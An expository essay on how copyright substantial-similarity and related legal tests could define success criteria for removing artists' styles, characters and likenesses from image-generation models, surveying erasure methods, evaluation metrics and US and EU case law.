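# Legal similarity standards as success criteria for removing styles and likenesses from generative models

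## What a promise to remove a style or a likeness has to specify

A removal promise is a developer's commitment that a generative model, or a service built on one, will no longer produce a named artist's style, a fictional character, or a real person's face or voice. Artists, studios and performers want such promises because generators can imitate them on request at almost no cost. To check whether a developer has kept a promise, somebody has to define which outputs still count as that style, character or person. The law offers two possible tests. In US copyright law, substantial similarity means that a copy took enough of a work's protected expression to infringe. Protected expression is the original way the work expresses something, not its ideas or stock elements. The right of publicity, which exists mostly under US state law, lets people control commercial use of their identity. The natural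 test there is recognisability, meaning whether people can tell whom a picture or voice refers to. Most engineers who work on removal use neither test and instead report automatic scores, which don't fully settle which outputs count.

### How a model comes to imitate someone

A text-to-image model consists mainly of a text encoder and an image generator. The encoder turns the words of a prompt into lists of numbers called embeddings. The generator, a diffusion model in most of the systems discussed here, starts from random noise and removes a little of it at each of about fifty steps until a picture remains. *TEA* (Farashah, Shi and colleagues, 2026) describes the encoder as the entry point through which the meaning of a prompt reaches the generator. During training, the developer adds noise to a huge number of captioned images and adjusts the model's parameters, its numerical weights, so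 that it predicts the noise better. Where many captions contain the words "Van Gogh", the model predicts better if it associates those words with swirling strokes and thick paint. The same happens with a celebrity's name and face.

At generation time, the system then amplifies the effect of the prompt, including whatever the artist's name contributes. At each step it predicts the noise twice, once with the prompt and once with an empty prompt, and moves the picture along the difference between the two predictions, multiplied by a factor. *EGLOCE* (Ahn, Yoon and Baik, 2026) uses a factor of 7.5, a common setting.

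Zhang, Zhang and Liu (2026) point out in *From Concept Erasure to Style Purification* that users can get much the same look without an artist's name by describing brushstrokes and textures. When they tested a filter that removes artists' names from prompts, the model still produced Van Gogh's style if the prompt described it or disguised his name with odd spellings, foreign languages or unusual characters.

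### Data removal and output suppression

In *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think*, Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024) insist on distinguishing two things that researchers call "unlearning." Data removal means taking chosen examples out of the training data, or changing the model to approximate one trained without them. Output suppression means making a model or service less likely to show certain content, regardless of what its parameters still contain. A developer can suppress outputs by training the model further or by putting a filter around the unchanged model.

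Machine unlearning began with data removal. Under the European Union's data protection law, in force since 2018, people can demand that companies delete their personal data, and engineers asked what such a demand would mean for a model already trained on it. Nobody can find and delete a single training example in a model's parameters as they could in a database. A developer can, however, delete the example from the training set and train a new model from scratch. The deleted example cannot have influenced the new model, so researchers call retraining the "gold standard" and judge methods that need less computation by how close they come to it. *A Survey on Generative Model Unlearning* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives the usual definition, under which a method succeeds if the distribution of models it produces is within some small distance ε of the distribution that retraining on the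 remaining data would produce. This definition is attractive because it requires no judgement about what any picture looks like.

Retraining a model without the removed data is the wrong standard for judging whether a style or a likeness has been removed. Feng and colleagues give three reasons why it cannot serve as a gold standard for generative models. It is too expensive, separate training runs produce different models, and the remaining data may resemble the removed samples so closely that the retrained model still generalises to them. The third reason matters most for styles and likenesses, and Bogen and colleagues illustrate it with Spiderman. If a developer deletes every copyrighted image of the character, photographs of people in Spiderman Halloween costumes may remain, and the new model may still produce something very like him. Also deleting everything to do with comic books, spiders,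 the colours red and blue, and the human form might prevent this, but it would wreck the model for other purposes. The retrained model can therefore serve as a baseline only after the developer has decided what belongs to "Spiderman", which is the question in dispute.

Suppression also cannot substitute for removal. If a statute or contract requires deletion of the training data, a model that merely stops showing the content has not complied. A filter that blocks Spiderman must contain enough information to recognize him, so the service as a whole still holds what the model has supposedly lost. A removal promise, as the term is used here, concerns outputs, so it is a promise of output suppression even if the developer calls it something else.

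### Concept erasure in outline

Most technical work on styles and likenesses goes under the name of concept erasure. In the standard fine-tuning version, the developer keeps a frozen copy of the original model and edits a second copy. Both copies receive the same half-noisy image. The frozen copy gets an empty prompt, the edited copy gets the prompt "Van Gogh", and training adjusts the edited copy until its prediction with the name matches the frozen copy's prediction without it. In the notation of Ahn and colleagues, training minimises

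‖ε_θ(z, c) − ε_θ*(z, ∅)‖² + λ · L_retain

where z is the noisy image, c the name, ∅ the empty prompt, θ the edited parameters and θ* the original ones. The term L_retain penalises changes on concepts that the developer wants to keep, and λ sets its weight. Once this has worked, the name no longer steers the picture anywhere in particular. There are many variants. Farashah and colleagues retrain only the text encoder, in seconds, until prompts with the target become indistinguishable from matched prompts without it. Xiong, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Semantic Surgery*, change no parameters at all and subtract the target from the prompt's embedding before generation starts. In each of these the developer specifies the target in words.

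### What the scores measure

The most common score for style removal comes from CLIP, a pair of neural networks that convert images and texts into vectors. They are trained on web data so that the vectors of an image and its caption point in similar directions. The CLIP score is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors, often multiplied by 100. Xiong and colleagues tried to remove the styles of 100 artists from a model while keeping those of 100 others, then prompted it with "Image in the style of" followed by each name. The average score between prompt and picture fell from 29.63 to 20.75 for the artists to be removed and barely changed for the others, from 28.90 to 28.84. *Orthogonal Concept Erasure for Diffusion Models* (2026) and *Closed-Form Concept Erasure via Double Projections* (2026) also treat a lower CLIP score as better style removal.

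This number measures how well a picture fits a phrase containing the artist's name, according to associations in CLIP's training data. The calculation doesn't use any of the artist's paintings, and no score marks the point at which the style is gone. In the comparison by Xiong and colleagues, one older method scored 19.66 on the artists it was meant to remove, lower than their own method's 20.75. But it also scored 19.55 on the artists it was meant to keep, so the low figure reflected general damage to styles.

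Ahn and colleagues ran into a worse problem with a method that lowers CLIP similarity directly at each step of image generation. It worked for objects but did little for artists' styles. Their explanation is that CLIP similarity reflects what a picture depicts but largely misses the fine texture, such as Van Gogh's brushwork, that makes up a style. Similarity to an artist's name can therefore fall without a difference people can see, and they print examples in which the picture barely changes. They selected and judged these images themselves, without a panel of viewers, so nobody knows how common such cases are. The examples are still enough to rule out CLIP as the only test of whether a promise has been kept, especially when the developer has tuned the model against CLIP.

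LPIPS (Learned Perceptual Image Patch Similarity) compares two images using the internal features of a trained vision network, and a larger value means a larger perceived difference. What the score measures therefore depends on the choice of the second image. Ahn and colleagues compare the edited model's output with the original model's, so their score measures how much the edit changed the picture. Shi, Farashah and colleagues (2026), in *Neighbor-Aware Localized Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, compare the output with real artwork by the artist, which is closer to what a removal promise is about. In both cases a ruined picture can score well because, as Zhang and colleagues object, LPIPS cannot separate lost style from lost content. They correct for this by subtracting a baseline distance. The field has not quite settled whether higher or lower values mean better removal.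 *EGLOCE* marks higher values as better in its results table but describes lower values as better in its text.

A style classifier is a program trained to assign pictures to artists. Sun, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *ActErase*, generated pictures from 50 prompts per artist and counted how often the target came first, or among the first three or five, in the classifier's ranking. Before any removal, Van Gogh came first for 80 per cent of the pictures and Picasso for 20 per cent. Leonardo da Vinci came first for none. On a first-place criterion, then, a developer could promise to remove Leonardo's style, do nothing, and pass. (Picasso was among the first three 98 per cent of the time, so the choice between first place and first three matters a great deal too.)

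Several groups now use a general-purpose AI model to judge whether a style has been removed. In *Concept Removal Guidance* (2026), GPT-4o recognised Van Gogh's style in 80 per cent of the original model's pictures and 10 per cent after removal. Thirty people then did the same task, choosing among five famous painters, and picked Van Gogh for 83.7 per cent of the pictures before removal and 25.9 per cent after. Guessing would give 20 per cent, so the removal looks substantial. But if a promise allowed failures in up to 15 per cent of outputs, the method would meet it by GPT-4o's answers and not by the viewers'. Using other AI models as judges also changed the ranking of removal methods.

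Comparisons across papers are even less reliable. *Concept Removal Guidance* and *EGLOCE* both report results for SAFREE, an existing suppression method, applied to Van Gogh in the same base model. The first reports 40 per cent recognition by GPT-4o, and the second reports 5 per cent by ChatGPT 5.1. Differences in prompts and sampling settings may explain part of the gap.

Researchers usually test the removal of faces with the GIPHY Celebrity Detector, an open-source program that matches a face to a celebrity's name. Xiong and colleagues removed 100 celebrities and found that the detector's first guess was the removed person in about 0.5 per cent of pictures, while it still identified the retained celebrities in about 93.6 per cent. Shi and colleagues used pictures of two celebrities together, one to remove and one to keep. They counted a failure whenever the first guess was the removed person,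 at any confidence, and credited a retained person only at a confidence of 0.9 or more. These rules are clear and stricter than most, but they measure only whether one program's best guess is the target, not whether friends or fans would recognise the face. The detector also can't test whether a model has removed a private person's likeness, because it only identifies celebrities.

### Seven things to fix in advance

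A success criterion is the written rule for deciding whether a developer has kept a removal promise. The gaps above suggest what it has to contain. The example here is a promise to remove the style of Kelly McKernan, a living American painter whose name is a standard test case in this literature.

| Element | What the criterion must state | What recent papers state for McKernan |
|---|---|---|
| Target | Which outputs count as the style, character or person | The name, as text |
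| Prompts tried | Which requests, how many, and whether any avoid the name | A set of 100 covering McKernan and the artists to keep (*Concept Removal Guidance*); 20 per artist (Shi and colleagues) |
| Reference set | The works, photographs or recordings for comparison | Real artwork, for the LPIPS score of Shi and colleagues; none for the AI judges |
| Assessor | The person, panel or program that decides | GPT-4o, GPT-5 or ChatGPT 5.1 |
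| Threshold | How much resemblance is too much | No stated degree; the AI judge's verdict settles it |
| Tolerated failure rate | The share of outputs that may cross the threshold | None; lower is better |
| Near neighbours | Similar content that the model must still produce | Tyler Edlin, Thomas Kinkade, Kilian Eng and *Ajin: Demi-Human* |

The prompts are the best-specified part of current practice, but most tests use few of them. If a model passes on all of 20 prompts, the true failure rate could be as high as 14 per cent at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. With 50 prompts, the bound is about 6 per cent. Many of the tests are also easy. In *Zero-Residual Concept Erasure via Progressive Alignment in Text-to-Image Model* (2025), the standard evaluation uses ten prompts per concept, each naming the target. Feng and colleagues note that early definitions of concept removal covered only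 this case, where the user supplies the concept, and that a model can meet those definitions and still produce the concept under other prompts.

A program always judges whether McKernan's style has been removed. The thirty viewers in *Concept Removal Guidance* judged only the Van Gogh pictures, perhaps because few people could recognize a McKernan. Researchers disagree about whether any program could apply a legal standard. Bogen and colleagues argue that no computable notion of similarity captures the copyright test, while other researchers have built vision-language models to apply it.

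Research papers tend to leave thresholds and failure rates as symbols. Xiong and colleagues define completeness as keeping the expected presence of the target below a safety threshold ε_safe, and require that the presence of everything else change by no more than ε_tol. They give neither symbol a value and compare methods by score. That is reasonable for research that aims to beat the previous method, but a painter who has received a promise needs to know at what point the developer has broken it.

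Near neighbours matter because removing a target can also remove them, which is called over-removal. Shi and colleagues removed ten dog breeds at once from an image model. MACE, an established method, suppressed the ten almost completely, but accuracy on the other breeds fell from 100 per cent to 1.5 per cent. Their own method kept accuracy on the other breeds at 91.9 per cent, but the removed breeds still appeared in 26.8 per cent of pictures. A developer can nearly always improve one of these figures at the expense of the other, so a criterion that covers only one is easy to meet.

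For dogs, it is fairly clear which concepts are neighbours. Shi and colleagues find neighbours automatically by searching Wikipedia titles for concrete, well-known terms close to the target, and *Beyond Text Prompts* (2026) introduces a separate score for whether related things survive, such as a camera when the target is a gun. Zhang and colleagues measured the damage that removal did to 24 other concepts per target, eight near, eight at middle distance and eight far. Of the eight concepts that suffered most, 46.5 per cent were near ones when the target was an object, but only 37 per cent were when it was an artist's style, on a measure that combines content and style. Damage from removing a style is therefore less concentrated among near concepts, and a short list of similar artists will miss much of it. The list for McKernan also looks improvised, because it includes *Ajin: Demi-Human*,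 which is a manga series and not an artist.

The promise must also specify what counts as the target. Farashah and colleagues define the risk that removal should reduce as the average, over prompts, of a function φ_c that equals 1 if and only if the output exhibits the concept c. An engineer can supply every other term in this definition, but they assume φ_c is given. Feng and colleagues likewise assume an "ideal discriminator" that recognises the target perfectly, and acknowledge that the main difficulty is telling whether an output contains the target. In experiments, a classifier or a GPT model takes the place of φ_c, so the concept is in practice defined by what that model labels as the concept.

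Suppose a service has removed "Kelly McKernan" and passes every test in the table. A user who never types the name generates three pictures. The first closely follows the composition of a particular McKernan painting, in different colours. The second shows a subject McKernan has never painted, in a style that collectors of the work would recognise at once. The third is a dreamy portrait that many illustrators could have made, but GPT-4o, asked to name an artist, answers "Kelly McKernan". Specifying the name, the prompts and the score does not settle which of these pictures breaks the promise.

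## The case for copyright's substantial-similarity test

Of those three pictures, the one that follows the composition of a McKernan painting in different colours would be the most familiar to a copyright lawyer. American courts have decided disputes of that kind for more than a century, and they now use the substantial-similarity test.

The best reason to write this test into a removal promise is that it marks the point at which an output can make somebody liable. A developer wants to know which pictures could lose it a lawsuit, and the artist or studio on the other side wants at least what a court would order. A looser standard would let the developer pass every test and still lose in court, while a stricter one would make it withhold pictures that nobody has a legal right to stop. Substantial similarity doesn't match liability exactly, because fair use excuses some substantially similar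 copies, and a developer may be liable for copies it made during training even if no output resembles a protected work. It is still a better guide to liability than a CLIP score of 20, which has no legal meaning.

The test also gives engineers a reasonable starting point for deciding which near neighbours of the removed content a model should still be able to draw. Courts compare only protected expression and leave ideas, facts and stock elements free for everyone to use. Lemley (2024), in *How Generative AI Turns Copyright Upside Down*, gives the standard reason, which is that copyright owners would otherwise control a whole concept or genre. (Lemley defends Stability AI, an image-model developer, in copyright suits, but this point is not controversial.) The Supreme Court treats this limit and fair use as the two safeguards that keep copyright compatible with free speech.

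Finally, judges publish their reasons, often with the two works printed side by side. Someone classifying a new output can find the most similar pair that a court has ruled on and argue by comparison. No such body of examples exists for the safety thresholds that research papers write as symbols without assigning values.

### Copying, and taking too much

A copyright owner has to prove that the defendant copied from the owner's work and that the copying took too much of what the law protects. Judge Jerome Frank separated these two questions in *Arnstein v. Porter*, which the federal appeals court in New York decided in 1946. Ira Arnstein, a songwriter, accused Cole Porter of plagiarising several songs. On whether Porter had copied at all, Frank allowed evidence that Porter had had access to the songs, along with expert analysis of similarities in the music. On whether Porter had taken too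 much, Frank wanted the reaction of ordinary listeners rather than a dissection of the music, because popular songs are written for them. The jury had to decide whether Porter had taken so much of what pleases such listeners that he had appropriated something belonging to Arnstein. A jury later found for Porter.

Any resemblance between two works can help to prove copying, but only resemblance in protected expression can show that the copying was improper. If a mapmaker invents a street and the same street appears on a rival's map, that is strong evidence of copying, even though one street name is hardly protected expression. The automatic scores used in concept erasure don't separate protected expression from other kinds of resemblance, so a high score might be a reason to suspect copying but can't show that it was improper.

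In a dispute over a generated image, the training data provides much of the evidence on the first question, whether the defendant copied the plaintiff's work. It may be unclear whether a human illustrator ever saw a drawing, but a developer's training set either contains the file or doesn't. A removal promise can omit this question. Suppose a developer retrains a model without any of an artist's paintings, and the model still produces a close match to one of them by coincidence. The artist might well lose in court, because independent creation isn't infringement, but the developer would still have broken its promise that the model would stop producing such pictures. A criterion built on copyright law should therefore presume copying and ask only whether the works are substantially similar, which makes it slightly stricter than the law.

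### Taking out what anyone may use

The usual method for isolating protected expression comes from a software case, *Computer Associates v. Altai*, which the same New York court decided in 1992. Altai sold a program in which about 30 per cent of one component came from Computer Associates' code, brought over by a programmer who had moved between the companies. When Altai found out, it identified the copied parts and had programmers who had not worked on the old version rewrite them, which is roughly what a developer does when removing a style or likeness from a model. The court then had to decide whether the new version still took too much.

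It proceeded in three steps:

1. Abstraction. The court describes the work at several levels of generality, from the individual lines of code up to the program's overall purpose.
2. Filtration. At each level it strikes out ideas, anything that efficiency or outside requirements dictated, and anything already in the public domain.
3. Comparison. It asks whether the defendant copied any of what is left, and how much that part matters to the plaintiff's work as a whole.

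Altai had to pay damages for the old version, but the rewritten one did not infringe. This is probably the closest that copyright law has come to judging a removal, and it's encouraging that the court could do it. The rewritten program still did the same job as the original, and the court did not count the resemblances that followed from that job against Altai.

For a painting of a heron at dusk, abstraction would produce descriptions ranging from "a bird", through "a heron standing among reeds in orange light", to the exact curve of the neck against the horizon. Filtration would remove the bird's anatomy, the colour of the sky at that hour, and the reeds, because herons commonly stand in them. The painter's particular arrangement of these elements would remain. A model could still produce herons at dusk, and an output would count against the developer only if it repeated that arrangement.

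Filtration taken too far could leave nothing to protect, because every picture consists of colours, lines and familiar subjects. Courts avoid this by protecting an original selection and arrangement of elements, even if nobody can own the elements separately. In *Feist v. Rural* (1991), the Supreme Court held that a competitor could copy the names and numbers in a telephone directory because they were facts and listing them alphabetically involved no creativity. A more inventive selection or arrangement could have earned protection. In *Roth Greeting Cards v. United Card* (1970), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for nine western states, protected greeting cards whose phrases were too common to own, because the defendant had copied the combination of words, lettering and artwork.

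The amount of protection also varies. In *Satava v. Lowry* (2003), a sculptor who made glass jellyfish encased in clear glass tried to stop a competitor from making similar ones. The Ninth Circuit observed that nature determines how jellyfish look and that artists had long encased things in glass, so the sculptor had a "thin" copyright, which only a nearly identical copy would infringe. The court later explained that protection is broader when there are more ways to express an idea. A film about an alien invasion gets broad protection because there are countless ways to make one, while a painting of a red ball on a blank canvas gets little because there are few. A removal criterion that follows the law therefore has to vary its threshold by target, allowing outputs to come closer to a simple work than to an elaborate one.

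Judges still find the test difficult to apply to images. Sobel (2024), in *Elements of Style*, calls it erratic and attributes this to its requirement that judges both take a picture apart and respond to it as a whole. Sobel also argues that a combination of stylistic choices can sometimes be protected expression, contrary to the slogan that nobody can copyright a style. The test is less difficult to apply to writing. In January 2026, the Ninth Circuit decided *Yonay v. Paramount*, in which the heirs of a journalist who had written about the US Navy's fighter school sued over *Top Gun: Maverick*. Hong, in *Top Gun and all that jazz*, presents the decision as a strict application of filtration. The case also shows that a plaintiff can't use a claim based on selection and arrangement simply to bring back everything the court has filtered out.

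### Two photographs of Michael Jordan

Of the pairs of works that courts have compared, the two photographs in *Rentmeester v. Nike* (9th Cir. 2018) are the most useful for judging generated images. In 1984 Jacobus Rentmeester photographed Michael Jordan, then a student, for *Life* magazine. He posed Jordan on a grassy hill, leaping toward a basketball hoop with his legs apart and the ball raised in his left hand. The pose came from ballet and wasn't how Jordan normally jumped. Nike paid $150 for temporary use of transparencies of the photograph. It then commissioned its own photograph of Jordan, leaping in much the same pose toward a hoop with the Chicago skyline behind him, and later based its "Jumpman" logo on that picture.

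At this stage, the court presumed that Nike had worked from Rentmeester's photograph, because Nike had access to it and the resemblance was plain. Rentmeester still lost, even though his photograph also received broad protection because a photographer can pose a leaping athlete in many ways.

The court treated the idea of Jordan leaping toward a hoop in a ballet pose as free for anyone to use, and compared how each photographer had carried it out. Jordan's limbs are bent in Rentmeester's photograph, which suggests forward movement, and straight in Nike's, which suggests that he is going up. Rentmeester made him a fairly small figure left of centre, with the hill in the foreground and a large sun low in the sky. Nike's photographer put him in the middle, where he dominates the frame, and left out any foreground. Rentmeester's hoop looks too far away for anybody to reach, while Nike's looks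 within easy reach. Because the photographers had made different choices about nearly everything except the idea, the majority held that no reasonable jury could find the photographs substantially similar, and it upheld the dismissal of the case before trial.

One of the three judges, John Owens, agreed with the others about the logo but thought it was too early to decide about the photographs without evidence or a jury. The judges had applied the same rules to the same two pictures and disagreed about whether the answer was obvious.

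Suppose a developer has promised to remove Rentmeester's photograph from a model, and the model responds to a request for "Michael Jordan leaping like a ballet dancer toward a hoop" with something like Nike's picture. Under the legal test the developer has kept its promise, because nobody can own the idea. This is so even though most people would say that the model still retains the photograph, and an image-similarity program might rate the two images as similar. For someone worried about over-removal, this is the right result. Jordan might have a separate complaint about the use of his likeness, but copyright in a photograph doesn't cover the face in it.

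### The jury's impression, and the tattoo of Miles Davis

In *Rentmeester*, the court compared the photographs under the extrinsic test, which covers objective similarities in protected expression. A judge can decide this test before trial, with help from experts. A plaintiff who passes it must also satisfy the intrinsic test, in which jurors decide, without expert help, whether an ordinary reasonable person would find the works substantially similar in "total concept and feel".

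The weakness of the second part became plain in the Ninth Circuit's *Sedlik v. Von Drachenberg* (2026). In 1989 the photographer Jeffrey Sedlik photographed the jazz musician Miles Davis with his fingers to his lips. Sedlik arranged the fingers to suggest a series of musical notes, adjusted Davis's hair, chose the clothes and jewellery, and set the lighting. In 2017 Katherine Von Drachenberg, a tattoo artist known as Kat Von D, tattooed the image on a friend's arm. She traced the photograph on a light box to make a stencil, then shaded the tattoo freehand with the photograph beside her. Her shop described the result online as "100% exactly the same as the reference."

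The jury saw the tattoo in person, on the friend's arm, and found that it was not substantially similar to the photograph. It reached the same verdict on a sketch and four social media posts. For four other posts, which showed the photograph in the background, Von Drachenberg conceded substantial similarity, but the jury found fair use. On January 2, 2026, a three-judge panel upheld the verdict. Under the circuit's precedents, the panel could not reconsider a jury's finding on the intrinsic test, and since Sedlik needed to win on both tests, it did not consider the extrinsic one.

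Two of the three judges then wrote that the intrinsic test should be abandoned. Judge Kim Wardlaw objected that the Copyright Act denies protection to concepts, so jurors should not be comparing works by their "total concept". A work's feel may also come from elements nobody owns. Wardlaw added that people with no training in either medium may miss what a tattooist took from a photograph, or may find that a tattoo and a photograph almost never feel alike. The opinion also cites the Eleventh Circuit on the opposite mistake, in which jurors who see that one work copies 90 per cent of another find it hard to say that nothing unlawful happened, even if the copy omits the small part that the law protects. Any program that reports overall similarity has the same problem, because its score can be high even when the protected part was not copied.

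Judge Anthony Johnstone traced how the test had changed since the court created it in 1977, in a case about McDonald's advertisements and a children's television show. Originally, the extrinsic part compared ideas and the intrinsic part compared expression. "Total concept and feel" was shorthand for a protected combination of elements, as in the greeting-card case. Over the next decade, judges moved more and more of the comparison of expression into the extrinsic part, and by 1990 the court called what was left of the intrinsic part "virtually devoid of analysis." Johnstone also noted that the arrangement favours defendants. A defendant who loses before a jury can ask the appeals court to filter out unprotected elements and reverse, but a losing plaintiff has no such remedy. The court has never overturned a jury's finding of no infringement on the intrinsic test.

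Both judges would have found that the tattoo infringed. Johnstone's opinion lists the matching features: the pose of the fingers, the facial expression, the hair, the shadows and highlights, and the camera's angle and focus. Sedlik had chosen or arranged all of them. Von Drachenberg had left out the black background, some clothing and part of a wrist, and had added movement to the hair, but not copying some parts of a work doesn't excuse copying others. I can't see how the comparison with *Rentmeester* would help von Drachenberg, because in that case the works differed in the very choices that the plaintiff had made.

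On June 9, 2026, the Ninth Circuit vacated the panel's opinion and ordered a rehearing before a larger group of its judges. That group heard argument on September 29, when Sedlik's lawyers urged it to abolish the intrinsic test, as Law360 reported in *En Banc 9th Circ. Mulls Copyright Test Change In Tattoo Case*. It does not appear to have ruled by early December. Until it rules, the two-part test remains the law in the circuit where Hollywood and most of the large AI developers are based.

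Law, disrupted's *Major Change in Copyright Law?* describes a replacement test in which a judge would first decide which elements of the work are protectable, and jurors would then decide only whether the defendant had copied them to a material extent. The podcast's host founded the law firm that represents Sedlik. Scholars are less united than the criticism suggests. IPPI's webinar notice, *Oct. 6 Panel on Sedlik* (2026), lists a brief from copyright scholars in support of Von Drachenberg. A law teacher quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Tattoo Copyright Case Sparks Calls to Replace 'Similarity' Test* said of the existing tests, "Frankly, it's just all vibes." There is, however, no agreed alternative to them.

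The two parties to a removal promise can adopt the extrinsic test without waiting for the court. They can list the protected elements in advance and have someone check each output against the list. This would be somewhat stricter than the standard for liability under current Ninth Circuit law, because a plaintiff who wins on the extrinsic test can still lose on the intrinsic test, which depends on the jury's impression. If the court abolishes the intrinsic test, most of that difference will disappear.

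### The European rule

The Court of Justice of the European Union rejected overall impression as a test a few weeks before the *Sedlik* panel ruled. Its judgment of December 4, 2025, in *Mio and konektra* covered two joined cases about furniture. In one, a Swedish design firm accused the retailer Mio of copying a dining table. In the other, the Swiss maker of the USM Haller modular shelving system objected to the online seller konektra offering parts from which customers could assemble the whole system.

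The court held that a national judge must first identify the work's creative elements, meaning those that reflect the author's free choices and personality, and then decide whether the defendant's product recognisably reproduces them. It does not matter whether the two objects make the same overall visual impression. The degree of originality does not matter either, so Europe has no direct equivalent of thin protection. A simple table, if it qualifies for copyright, gets the same scope of protection as an elaborate one.

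"Recognisably" here refers to the creative elements of a work, not to whether people can recognise a person. The European rule is close to the extrinsic half of the American test, and a list of protected elements could be used under both. The two could still give different results for a work like the glass jellyfish. To find infringement, an American court would require a nearly identical copy, while a European court that found the sculpture original would only need to recognise its creative elements in the other sculpture.

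### When the target is a character

A character is harder to pin down than a photograph, because it appears in many works and never looks quite the same. In *DC Comics v. Towle* (2015), Mark Towle had built and sold replicas of the Batmobile, and argued that copyright didn't cover a car. The Ninth Circuit held that it covered this one, and set three conditions for protecting a character apart from the works in which it appears:

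- It has physical as well as conceptual qualities.
- It is sufficiently delineated to be recognisable as the same character whenever it appears, with consistent traits, though its appearance may change.
- It is especially distinctive and contains some unique elements of expression.

The Batmobile had changed shape repeatedly since the 1940s but remained a high-tech, bat-themed crime-fighting car with a famous name. By contrast, in *Daniels v. Walt Disney* (2020), the court refused protection to the Moodsters, five colour-coded characters who each stood for an emotion, partly because their looks and names had changed between versions. In 2025 it also refused protection to "Eleanor", the name given to a series of cars in *Gone in 60 Seconds* and related films.

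Copyright protects a character even in new settings, which is important for a promise to remove that character from a model. Composition decided the Jordan case, but it matters little when a model draws Batman's car in a setting no comic has shown, such as a supermarket car park. Small changes to the character also do little to avoid infringement. In the 1977 case, the court upheld the jury's finding of infringement even though McDonald's character Mayor McCheese differed from the television character H.R. Pufnstuf in clothing, colours and features.

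### A criterion for Darth Vader

Film studios are suing an AI developer over characters including Darth Vader, who would almost certainly satisfy the conditions in *Towle*. The table shows how far US case law defines the seven parts of a success criterion for removing him from a model.

| Element | What the case law supplies | A draft for Darth Vader |
|---|---|---|
| Target | The character's distinctive traits, without ideas and stock elements | The flared black helmet, angular mask with a triangular grille, chest panel and cape, in combination and in any setting |
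| Prompts tried | No rule | For the parties to agree; should include descriptions that avoid the name |
| Reference set | The copyrighted works in which the character appears | Stills from listed films, covering his main variations |
| Assessor | A judge for objective similarity; in the Ninth Circuit, jurors for overall impression | One person to approve the list of traits, others to compare outputs with it |
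| Threshold | Substantial similarity in protected expression; near-identity if protection is thin | Enough of the listed traits together to reproduce the distinctive design; no number |
| Tolerated failure rate | No rule | For the parties to agree |
| Near neighbours | Which material is free to use, but no duty to keep producing it | Samurai armour, masked knights, villains in black capes |

The case law is most useful for the target and the near neighbours. A samurai helmet is a historical object and a villain in a black cape is a stock figure, so it should not count as a failure if the model still produces either. But copyright law only stops owners from claiming these things. It doesn't require an image model to produce them, and a developer that blocked every dark helmet would infringe nothing. The parties have to add a requirement that the model can still produce such pictures, along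 with a way to measure this.

Courts have had no reason to set rules about prompts, because they judge a work that already exists. A model can produce an unlimited number of pictures, so somebody must choose which ones to examine. Courts have also not set an acceptable failure rate, because a copyright owner can sue over a single infringing picture, and a defendant gains little by showing that the other 999 were fine. Read literally, the legal standard would be a failure rate of zero, which no test on a sample can establish. Even showing with 95 per cent confidence that fewer than one output in a thousand fails would take about 3,000 outputs without a failure.

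The draft also produces at least one awkward result. A realistic picture of a child in a Darth Vader Halloween costume displays every trait on the list, so it counts as a failure. A studio might be happy with that or not care. If the parties want the model to keep producing such pictures, they need to add an exception to the similarity test.

### Disney v. Midjourney

The case most likely to produce a ruling on generated characters is in the federal district court in Los Angeles. Disney and Universal sued the image-generation company Midjourney in June 2025, and the court has since joined their case with a similar one from Warner Bros. Grant (2026) reports in *Midjourney strikes back* that the studios own rights in characters including Superman, Bugs Bunny, Bart Simpson, Yoda and Darth Vader. They object to Midjourney's training on images of their characters and to the pictures its users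 can generate. Midjourney's main defence is fair use. It has also sought evidence of how the studios themselves use AI, arguing that similar conduct by them would show that the industry considers the practice fair.

The case is still in discovery. On September 29, 2026, a magistrate judge approved an agreement requiring Midjourney to hand over a complete copy of the images and videos, with captions, used to train versions 4 to 8 of its image model and its video model (PayAuthors, *Magistrate judge approves a protocol under which Midjourney must copy all image*, 2026). This data should largely settle whether Midjourney had copies of the studios' works, but it won't settle which outputs take too much from them.

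Midjourney has also asked the court to reject the claim that it contributed to infringement by others, citing a March 2026 Supreme Court decision that limited such liability for internet providers. The studios replied in August that the decision still allows claims against companies that intentionally promote infringement, as Law360 reported in *Disney, Warner Fight AI Co.'s Bid To Trim Copyright Case*. The motion was still pending in the autumn. No judge in the case has yet compared a generated Darth Vader with the original, and none may need to if Midjourney wins on fair use or the parties settle.

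## Three readings of copyright in artistic style

A style is harder to specify in a contract than Darth Vader's helmet, mask and cape, and lawyers disagree about whether copyright protects style at all. The best-known example dates from late March 2025, when OpenAI improved ChatGPT's image generator and users began turning their photographs into pictures in the style of Studio Ghibli, the Japanese animation company behind *My Neighbor Totoro* and *Princess Mononoke*. Authors Alliance's *Ghibli, Ghiblification, Copyright and Style* recounts that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, adopted a Ghibli-style portrait of himself and reported a million new users in one hour, while some angry fans hoped that "everyone" would be sued.

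Suppose OpenAI had promised the studio to remove its style. Whether copyright law could define what that promise requires depends on how one reads the law. One line of cases treats style as a technique that anyone may use. Sobel argues that copyright sometimes protects some of what people call style. Buccafusco, in *Copyrighting Style* (2025), argues that a copy should infringe only if it takes both a work's style and its subject.

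### Steinberg's Manhattan

Each of these readings has to account for a film poster. On March 29, 1976, *The New Yorker* published a cover by Saul Steinberg, usually called *View of the World from 9th Avenue*, that makes fun of New Yorkers' sense of geography. Four blocks of Manhattan, with cars, pedestrians and water towers, fill the lower half. Beyond the Hudson River, the drawing shows a brown strip labelled "Jersey", a green patch with a few rocks and place names representing the rest of the country, the Pacific, and three flat lumps for China, Japan and Russia.

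Columbia Pictures later advertised *Moscow on the Hudson*, a film about a Russian who defects in New York, with a poster showing the view east instead. The film's three main characters stand in front of four blocks of Manhattan, followed by the Atlantic, London, Paris, Rome (represented by the Leaning Tower of Pisa), and Moscow on the horizon. Columbia's art director had bought Steinberg's poster and hung it in his office, and he told the illustrator he hired to use it to make New York more recognisable.

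Stanton (1987), in *Steinberg v. Columbia Pictures Industries, Inc*, ruled for Steinberg without a trial. The judge accepted that nobody could own the idea of a self-centred map of the world, but found that Columbia had taken far more than the idea. Steinberg's picture and Columbia's poster both show the view straight down a wide two-way cross street, although most cross streets in New York are one-way. Steinberg had invented his buildings, but the poster has the same windows and ornaments, sometimes on different corners, and the same mistakes in the shadows. Both pictures have a thin band of blue wash for the sky, a red horizon and childlike, spiky lettering. Stanton called the stylistic relationship between them significant because "style is one ingredient of 'expression'", and people who think copyright protects style have quoted those words ever since.

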